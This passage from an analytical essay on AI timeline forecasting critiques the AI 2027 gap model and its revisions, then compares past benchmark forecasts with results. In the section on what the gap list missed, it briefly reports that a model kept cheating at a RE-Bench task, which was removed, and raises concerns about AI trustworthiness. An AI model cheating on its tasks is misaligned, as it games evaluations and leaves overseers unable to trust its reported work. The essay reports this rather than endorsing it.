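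The assumed ceiling, L, matters because the odds, score / (L − score), grow by a constant factor in each period. For the score to rise from 0.6 to 1.5, the odds have to grow sevenfold if the ceiling is 2.0, and almost sixteenfold if it is 1.67, the average of METR's estimates for the seven tasks. If the ceiling is 1.4, the score can never reach 1.5.

In mid-2025, a computational physicist reviewed the model's code and fitted the ceiling along with the other parameters. In the best fit, RE-Bench scores were already close to their maximum. The authors replied that this fit made no sense because reference solutions are known to score 1.0. They were right about that, but the exchange shows that the data did not determine the date.

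The physicist also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve and instead drew the saturation date from ranges the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that saturation would fall between September 2025 and January 2031, while Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026. The authors defended adjusting the curve by intuition but agreed that they should have explained it better. They also conceded that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, since they had started building the model before METR published its time horizons.

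### The list of gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic defined the gaps as a series of milestones, each adding a new requirement to all the earlier ones. The table gives the median number of months for each gap at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish clearly specified projects that take a person weeks, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
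| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run in the required numbers at the required speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
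| Other gaps | Anything not listed above | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Data supports some of these numbers much better than others. In Lifland's central estimates, the 80% time horizon grows from under three hours to about 90 hours. That is five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months each, close to the 18 months that the simulation produced.

For feedback loops, Jurkovic guessed that taking away RE-Bench's automatic scoring would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real projects are much harder to check than RE-Bench without its scores. He then multiplied by 10% to 50% because a system that had passed the earlier milestones would already have learned part of the skill. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it returned 0.8 to 45 months. He also looked for evidence in METR's results, where AI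 had reached a given success rate on untidy tasks 7 to 15 months after reaching it on tidy ones, but he still called his estimate mostly an intuitive guess.

FutureSearch disagreed most about this gap. It pointed out that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so they may depend heavily on feedback that real projects don't provide. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch added a rough intuition that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI system that can do it is unlikely to take much less than six months, because researchers need at least that long to produce examples or check results. This isn't decisive, since a system might learn from short tasks and carry the skill over to long ones.

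FutureSearch also estimated 11 months for engineering complexity, compared with Lifland's 3. Lifland had treated the size of codebase AI can handle as another quantity that doubles at regular intervals. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from making a small change, and that developers might have to create artificial examples to train AI on.

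Forecasters who expect the same scores can still expect very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company, who disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about human-level AI. Schwarz reports a similar division here. FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about when RE-Bench would saturate, but its total differs from Lifland's by 32 months. In the table, 12 of those months come from feedback loops and 9 from the entry for unknown problems.

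The simulation gave these median dates for the superhuman coder:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for factors outside the model | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

None of the final medians is 2027, the year in the scenario. According to a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, the scenario's authors all considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year. It was also lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

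### Why the medians don't add up

The totals in the gap table are convenient for comparison, but they are sums of medians, which usually differ from the median of the sum. Suppose a project has two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 10 months. Each median is 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 20 months, so the median total is 11 months.

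The median total is higher because the estimates are lopsided. A gap with a median of 3 months can run over by 7 months but can't finish more than 3 months early. With several gaps, at least one is likely to run over badly. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates are lopsided in the same way. For example, Lifland's 80% range for engineering complexity runs from half a month to 18 months.

If the gaps always ran late or early together, the sum of their medians would equal the median total. In the example, the only possible totals would be 2, 6 and 20, and the median would be 6. The model uses a correlation of 0.7 between gaps, which is closer to this case than to independence. With that correlation, Lifland's median total is roughly 50 months instead of 43.

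Adding the gaps can also overstate the distance. Developers may work on several problems at once, and one advance may solve more than one of them. If AI closed all of Lifland's gaps in parallel, the total time would be that of the slowest gap, 18 months. To avoid double counting, the model defines each gap as the extra time needed after the previous milestone, so the sum is correct only if the forecasters left out work that earlier milestones would have covered. Lifland made such a deduction for feedback loops, but it was his roughest guess.

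### The entry for unknown problems

The last row of the gap table adds time for hidden work. *Timelines Forecast* describes this row as "accounting for unknown unknowns". Lifland and Jurkovic gave no further reasons for their estimates of 5.5 and 3 months. The reasons given for FutureSearch's estimate of 14.7 months repeat those for its feedback-loops estimate, apparently by mistake. Schwarz later said the main candidate for a hidden obstacle was that teams of agents might struggle to communicate and divide up work.

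Nobody can estimate unknown problems from data about known ones, so it is worth seeing how much the totals depend on this row.

| Size of the "other gaps" entry | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 43 months | 33 months | 75 months |
| Doubled | 48 | 36 | 89 |
| Quadrupled | 59 | 42 | 119 |

Doubling the allowance for unknowns makes little difference to Lifland's or Jurkovic's total. Quadrupling it adds 39% to Lifland's total and 59% to FutureSearch's, so the totals of the forecasters who allowed most for unknowns would also change most if they had misjudged them.

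Newman's argument that solving problems reveals new ones gives another way to judge the entry. In the earlier formula, n / (1 − k), n is now the months of known work and k is the months of new work that each month of work reveals. Lifland's six named gaps add up to 37 months and his total is 42.5, which implies a k of 0.13. Jurkovic's numbers imply a k of 0.09, and FutureSearch's imply 0.20. If k were 0.5, Lifland's total would be 74 months, about the same as FutureSearch's.

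Software engineering may well bring fewer surprises than driving did, because developers can test code cheaply and the target is narrow. Still, a k of 0.13 is right only if the forecasters could already name almost nine-tenths of the remaining work in April 2025.

### Converting the total to calendar time

AI that helps with research should make later gaps close faster. Lifland's central estimate was that superhuman coders would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) by 8.5. He assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress, so multiplying their pace by m multiplies the overall pace by (m + 1) / 2.

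The multiplier rises gradually as AI closes the gaps. If it starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, its value after a share x of the work should have been

m = 1 + 0.1 × 75ˣ

Because of a programming mistake, the code instead calculated

m = 1.1 × 7.7ˣ

Both formulas give the same values at the beginning and the end, but halfway through, the correct multiplier is 1.87 and the mistaken one is 3.06. In a simplified calculation with Lifland's 43 months, the correct formula gives about 28 calendar months and the mistaken one about 22. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and said it had moved the median in the full model by about nine months. Doubling Lifland's entry for unknown problems would have changed the simulation's result by less than that.

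The physicist had noticed a symptom of this error six months earlier. Running the model backwards from 2025 gave a multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that researchers then worked more slowly than people with no AI. It also implied that AI was improving about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The correct formula avoids this problem because its multiplier approaches 1 as it is run further back in time. The authors said at the time that they hadn't been able to examine this part of the critique in depth.

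They did accept several other points and awarded the physicist a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model, and they withdrew one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. But they still defended publishing a model with so many intuitive inputs, calling it the "least bad" available and arguing that publication let others find its faults. The physicist objected to treating rough models as rigorous research and, most of all, to basing life decisions on them, but not to rough models as such.

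Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved Lifland's median for the gap model from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change, which added eight months, was to assume that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last.

### The objection from bottlenecks

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman raised a different objection to the speed-up. If AI fails to speed up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. The gap model assumes that algorithmic progress can go 8.5 times faster, which by the same rule is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up is less than 12% of the total.

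One reply was that AI only as good as people at the slow activities could still do them 30 times faster. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one AI 2027 author endorsed this reply and said the forecast already took bottlenecks into account. Newman later conceded, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that he had misunderstood parts of the model. He still found the model's very high speed-ups hard to accept, but said his intuition might be wrong.

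The reply works for thinking and typing, but not for an experiment that has to run for a week on scarce chips. The 2025 gap model did not represent that limit.

The same author also accepted Newman's criticism that a forecast made by something like planning probably needs correcting, because people who plan a project tend to underestimate how long it will take. A gap model closely resembles a project plan, since it puts tasks in order and gives each a duration.

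### Back to a single threshold

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier models with the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model extends METR's time-horizon trend to whatever horizon the forecaster thinks is enough to automate coding, rather than using a list of gaps. It also calculates how computing power, researchers and AI assistance will change the speed of the trend. A further stage models "research taste", the ability to choose and learn from experiments.

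The change is surprising because in May 2025 Lifland gave more weight to the gap model than to a simpler extrapolation of time horizons. He thought it useful to spell out the gaps rather than raise the required horizon to cover them. Users of the new model have to raise the required horizon.

Lifland's 2025 estimates show how a single threshold can account for a list of missing capabilities. He thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six months on real work, but he set the threshold on METR's tasks at ten years, partly to allow for what those tasks leave out. This twentyfold increase is 4.3 doublings, which take about 19 months at his doubling time of 4.5 months. In the gap model, the rows other than those for time horizon and for cost and speed add up to 17.6 months. The two methods agree well, though Lifland supplied the judgements for both. Those judgements are harder to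 see in the ten-year threshold, for which his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The target also changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. An automated coder can replace an AI company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as a superhuman coder, so it should arrive earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives the forecasters' overall medians, which include their adjustments for factors outside the models.

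| Forecast published | Target | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The first two rows understate how much the forecasters' views changed, because the later dates are for an easier target. For the superhuman coder, the new model's central case was December 2031, five years later than the earlier time-horizon model's. The group attributed about two of those years to AI helping research less before it can fully automate coding. It attributed one year each to slower growth in computing and staff, limited computing power for experiments, and updated estimates, mostly of how fast time horizons grow. Most of the correction therefore concerned the speed of research, and very little came from adding gaps to the list.

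Forecasters using the new model still have to guess about the unknown, but they now make that allowance outside the model instead of in its own row. Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he did.

The new model is also complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and offers an alternative with eight. METR says that detail can make a model more accurate, but also more sensitive to its assumptions and harder to understand. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, yet their forecasts differ by two years. According to AI Futures Project, the biggest reason outside the model is a "pure vibes-level difference" over how far away progress in coding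 agents feels.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

By August 2026, AI Futures Project had concluded that time horizons were a weak basis for the forecast, because it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other measures of progress, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. It prefers coding uplift.

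A simple version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If u is the uplift now and U is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers,

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20. Reaching the threshold would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure.

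| Current uplift | Basis | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The three measures gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier than in April. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three versions share the same projections of computing power and research, and the same people chose the parameters. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices. Its forecasts also now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a pause or a new law would not show that the model was wrong.

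### What the list caught and what it left out

The separate rows of the 2025 model have one clear advantage over a single threshold: later evidence can bear on one row at a time. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, but only if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. The time horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter, more like hours or days than months.

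If that is right, the gap in the first row of the table was shrinking faster than Lifland's 18 months implied, at least at a 50% success rate. Much of the remaining distance lay in work that is hard to check, which was the largest gap in FutureSearch's forecast. A forecaster with only a single threshold of ten years would not know from the same evidence whether to raise or lower it.

A list of missing capabilities doesn't help forecasters account for one that it omits. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, suggested that "epistemics and alignment" might hold back the automated coder, meaning roughly whether AI systems judge their own work soundly and do what their developers intend. The 2025 list had no row for this, although there had been a warning sign in the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic had removed a RE-Bench task because the best model kept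 cheating at it. That was reasonable for measuring what the model could do, but a company can't remove the parts of its work at which an agent cheats.

Coding uplift would reflect this problem even if nobody had thought of it, because engineers save less time when they have to check whether an agent has cheated. But a single uplift figure doesn't show what is limiting it. Halstead worries that AI's technical ability may improve faster than its trustworthiness. If so, the uplift trend would slow at a point that neither the past figures nor the 2025 list could have revealed.

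## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters can test a method on past data, which is called a backtest, or they can register a forecast and wait for the outcome. A backtest is quick, but the person running it already knows the outcome and can adjust the method until it fits. Nobody can do that with a registered forecast, so an accurate one is stronger evidence than an equally accurate backtest.

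In both cases, the size of the error means little by itself. Someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature to within three degrees has no skill if assuming that tomorrow will be like today does just as well. Forecasters therefore compare their error with that of a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecast's error / simple rule's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than the rule has a skill of 0.

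Any forecasting method looks good when compared with a weak baseline. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and predicted each model's score on the next period's questions from its earlier scores. Using only the latest score instead of the average of all earlier ones cut the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. The models stayed the same while the questions changed, so the experiment isn't evidence about how fast AI improves. But it does suggest that "the same as last time" is a harder baseline to beat than a long-run average.

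If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% ranges for many questions, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them. A forecaster with small errors can still be badly calibrated if the ranges are too narrow, and well-calibrated ranges can be too wide to be useful.

### Backtests of benchmark scores

Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early backtest, on models that are now obsolete. Owen fitted curves relating scores to the computing power used in training, then extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. If the true score on a task was 50%, the forecast would typically be around 32% or 68%.

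In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) had used records of earlier experiments on the same family of tasks to try to predict results for new combinations of model, size and task. This is closer to filling gaps in a table than to forecasting how models that nobody has built will perform.

Single tasks are harder to predict partly because of how researchers score them. Training loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the text that comes next, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, with most of the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability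 of the correct option has doubled, but the larger model chooses the wrong one, so the score drops from 1 to 0.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. One was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. For about 90% of its questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. Measuring that probability relative to the other options reduced the share to 40%, and marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Averaging over many questions cancels some of these reversals, which fits Owen's smaller error for averages, but this doesn't help a forecaster whose target depends on one narrow skill.

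Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. Two of the methods predict the score directly from computing power or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

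z = c × input + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

They tried two measures for z. One was a model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers, and the other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table gives the square root of the average squared error for the best models of their time.

| Route to the score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
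|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than computing power in both two-step methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But the table doesn't show whether any of the six methods beats a forecast of no change, because it doesn't include one. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that few models counted as the best of their time and that some test periods lasted only two months.

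Errors over longer periods can be much larger. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's capability by comparing it with older reference models. On science tasks, the average squared error was 0.25 when the reference models came from late 2025, 0.47 when they came from early 2025, and 10.39 when they came from 2023. The typical error, measured as the square root of these figures, was roughly six times as large with the 2023 models as with the late 2025 models.

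A change of benchmark can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems' time horizons on METR's original task suite and its successor. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with only seven systems the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. At a ratio of 1.2, a doubling time of seven months on the old suite becomes 5.8 months on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted seven months on the old suite but was scored on the new one would seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

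Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit came from METR's newer suite. That share isn't typical of AI research as a whole, because he chose the systems for a particular analysis. But backtests that rely on the same programme's measurements aren't independent of one another.

### Forecasts registered for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. A month after the survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, using a formula based on release dates and Elo ratings. The table can therefore compare the formula's forecasts with the survey's.

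| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

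On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's average error was 10 points. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 40 points, so the survey's skill was about 0.75. This somewhat overstates the respondents' foresight, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and anyone who answered late could start from those scores. With those scores as the baseline, the survey's skill was about two-thirds, which is still good.

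The formula came slightly closer than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but was far too low on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had based the RE-Bench forecast on agents that METR had made little effort to optimise, and had warned that it might be too conservative. They expected a score of 1, the level of METR's reference solution, around December 2026, but the best system passed it at least a year earlier. This was inside their 95% range, but that range covered nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

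The crowd also erred in both directions. It was too optimistic about software repairs and too pessimistic about cybersecurity and computer use, so no single correction would have fixed all its forecasts. According to AI Futures Project, respondents also overestimated how much the public would care about AI and underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, even though people often say that commercial use lags behind benchmarks.

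The AI 2027 scenario made bolder forecasts, including that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points rather than 13, or 19% of the predicted gain. Across all its quantitative predictions, the group judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 and 16 months, respectively.

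A grade of 65% or 75% is respectable for a scenario that many readers considered absurdly fast. But the group graded only the early part, in which AI gets steadily better at measurable tasks. The more controversial part, in which AI takes over AI research, was not due until 2027.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The median forecasts were about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt says that progress was "much faster than predicted".

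The forecasters seem to have assumed a reasonable growth curve. If the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each year, going from a score of 6.9% to 52% in four years requires a factor of about 1.96. One year of growth at that rate gives 12.7%, almost exactly their forecast for 2022. The odds actually grew almost fourteenfold in the first year, nearly as much as the forecasters had expected in four.

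The forecasters were still less pessimistic than many researchers. Steinhardt was surprised by their forecast of 52% and wasn't sure his own range would have included even 50%. Someone else had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasts for other benchmarks missed in both directions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, forecasters expected 57% by June 2022 and the best model scored 68%. Their forecasts were slightly too low for recognising actions in video and slightly too high for recognising images altered to fool the model. Both large misses were on tests of language models, so a single underestimate of how fast those models were improving might explain them.

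In the first year, the results on MATH and MMLU both fell far outside Hypermind's ranges. Forecasters then had a chance to correct themselves, and Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the next MATH result fell inside the range but the next MMLU result again fell far outside it. If these had been well-calibrated 90% ranges on four unrelated questions, three or more misses would happen about once in 270 times. The evidence against the forecasters is weaker than this figure suggests, because the questions were related and the platform may have forced them to give narrower ranges than they wanted. Still, Steinhardt had publicly called the second MMLU forecast too low before the result came in.

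A simple method suggested in a reader's comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, the first review, might have given a better forecast. The method is to look at how scores changed on earlier benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecast for MATH based on that precedent would have been almost right. But the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the MATH result, and acknowledged the hindsight. A fair test would use every benchmark released before 2021, including those on which scores hardly moved.

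In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, a step in the game's ranking system, each year. At that rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, also guessed ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The trend had measured progress in one family of methods, which DeepMind combined with deep neural networks.

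Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence looked even less promising. Every two years, a blind contest called CASP asks teams to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory result. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed around 40 or below for the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. A forecast of no change would have worked well for ten years, then failed in 2018 and 2020, when a good forecast was most useful. A forecaster who expected the 2018 gain to repeat would still have predicted only the high 70s for 2020.

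More recently, a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast a best score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The actual best score was 33%, so the odds of solving a problem were about three times what the panel expected.

Go, AlphaFold, and the failed forecasts about self-driving cars and radiology are too selective a sample to show how often forecasters are wrong. Steinhardt's questions and the 2025 survey are better evidence because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Together they suggest that forecasters underestimate scores more often than they overestimate them, but include too few benchmarks to show reliably how much to adjust a forecast.

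AI systems don't yet forecast scientific progress reliably either. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. The models were right between 45% and 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. All six also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4.

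The forecasts' lateness is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because the dataset contains only advances that had already happened. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, and so predicts two years for each. If researchers check after one year and count only the advances that have arrived, those will have taken six months on average, and the forecaster will look 18 months too slow despite having made no mistake.

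### Tests that saturated ahead of schedule

Some recent benchmarks have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year. The February 2026 scores for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC-AGI puzzles, come from Sarma and colleagues. The other later scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, and from Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
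|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | under 10%, March 2025 | about 85%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive games) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

In March 2026, a forecaster had almost no trend in ARC-AGI-3 scores to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that scores on a test that is much too hard stay near zero even as abilities improve, so a forecaster can't tell from a low score whether systems need one year or ten to reach a high one.

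Scores are also harder to compare over time than the table suggests. Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test, the first with 50 problems and the second with 43. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A registered forecast that AI would pass 90% by the end of 2026 would have been right or wrong depending on the harness. ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare models.

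ARC Prize also said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. That caveat matters because the ARC-AGI tests come closer than most benchmarks to measuring the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, which sceptics say is missing. Sarma and colleagues had already asked whether the ARC-AGI-2 scores showed better abstract reasoning or better ways of handling that kind of puzzle, which nobody can tell from the scores alone. The rapid rise in scores is good evidence against predictions that AI systems would be stuck on such puzzles for years, but weak evidence about how much else they can now learn.

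A forecast about a score can also come true for the wrong reason. Sarma and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in 57% of MMLU questions, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. They also describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but someone who forecast 24% for that month couldn't be sure how much of the score reflected mathematical ability rather than prior exposure to the problems.

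People who build benchmarks can underestimate progress even when they try to allow for it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed MirrorCode, in which an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He intended it to be very hard, but AI had saturated many of the early tasks before he finished the benchmark. AI recreated one program of about 16,000 lines, a task he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. However, the specification is unusually precise, and an agent can compare its program's output with the original's any number of times.

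His colleague Greg Burnham thinks a benchmark saturated on release is still useful, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. He also points out that some benchmarks take longer to saturate. GPQA came out at the end of 2023, before today's kind of reasoning model, and in his view was saturated only about two years later.

### Forecasts of the target itself

Fewer forecasts about the target have been settled than forecasts about sub-tasks, by a wide margin, and those settled forecasts about the target are a biased sample. A forecast of AGI by 1985 has already failed, but a forecast of AGI by 2040 can't be judged yet. Until AGI arrives, every forecast that can be settled will have been too early, even if most forecasts eventually prove too late. A list of failed forecasts like Herbert Simon's therefore can't show whether today's forecasts are too early.

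Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Most such predictions were informal and had vaguely defined targets. The review is a reason not to defer to experts on dates, but it doesn't provide a more reliable estimate.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question with a definite target, the first "weakly general" AI system. The forecasters' median moved from 2027 to 2028, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026, although scores on most benchmarks had risen in the meantime. This looks like evidence that forecasters thought AI was further from general intelligence than before. The question's requirements make that doubtful. A single system has to do all of the following:

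- pass a demanding Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd schemas
- do better than 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, having trained on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

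Current models can easily do well on SAT mathematics, but most have probably been trained on more than ten of the exams. Somebody also has to organise the Turing test and have the same system learn an old video game. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone arranges these tests, and a forecaster can learn very little about that from a higher score on FrontierMath.

The median would also tend to move later without any bad news. Suppose forecasters think the event has a constant chance of happening each month, and the median wait is two years. If a year passes without it, the median wait is still two years, so the median date is a year later. A slip from 2027 to 2028 is about what one would expect after a year in which nobody met the conditions, and does not imply that forecasters thought progress had slowed.

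The record therefore tests the trend premise much better than the threshold premise. Benchmark forecasts for the following year can be checked within a year, and some forecasters have made them skillfully. A forecaster who gets these right may still be wrong about which score corresponds to the target. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones.

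RE-Bench shows that a forecast of benchmark progress can be accurate without settling how near the harder goal is. The survey's median forecast of 1.1 was almost exactly right, and by the end of 2025 the best system had done better than METR's reference solution. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland could accept that score and still expect an automated coder to be years away, because neither thought a score of 1.1 was enough.

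Forecasters could test the threshold premise before AGI arrives by registering what they expect to see at a given score. For example, they might predict that within six months of an AI system scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench, an AI company will let agents run a whole research project without an engineer checking their code. If no company has done so by then, the threshold was too low or the benchmark left something out.

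## Experiments that compare benchmark success with real work

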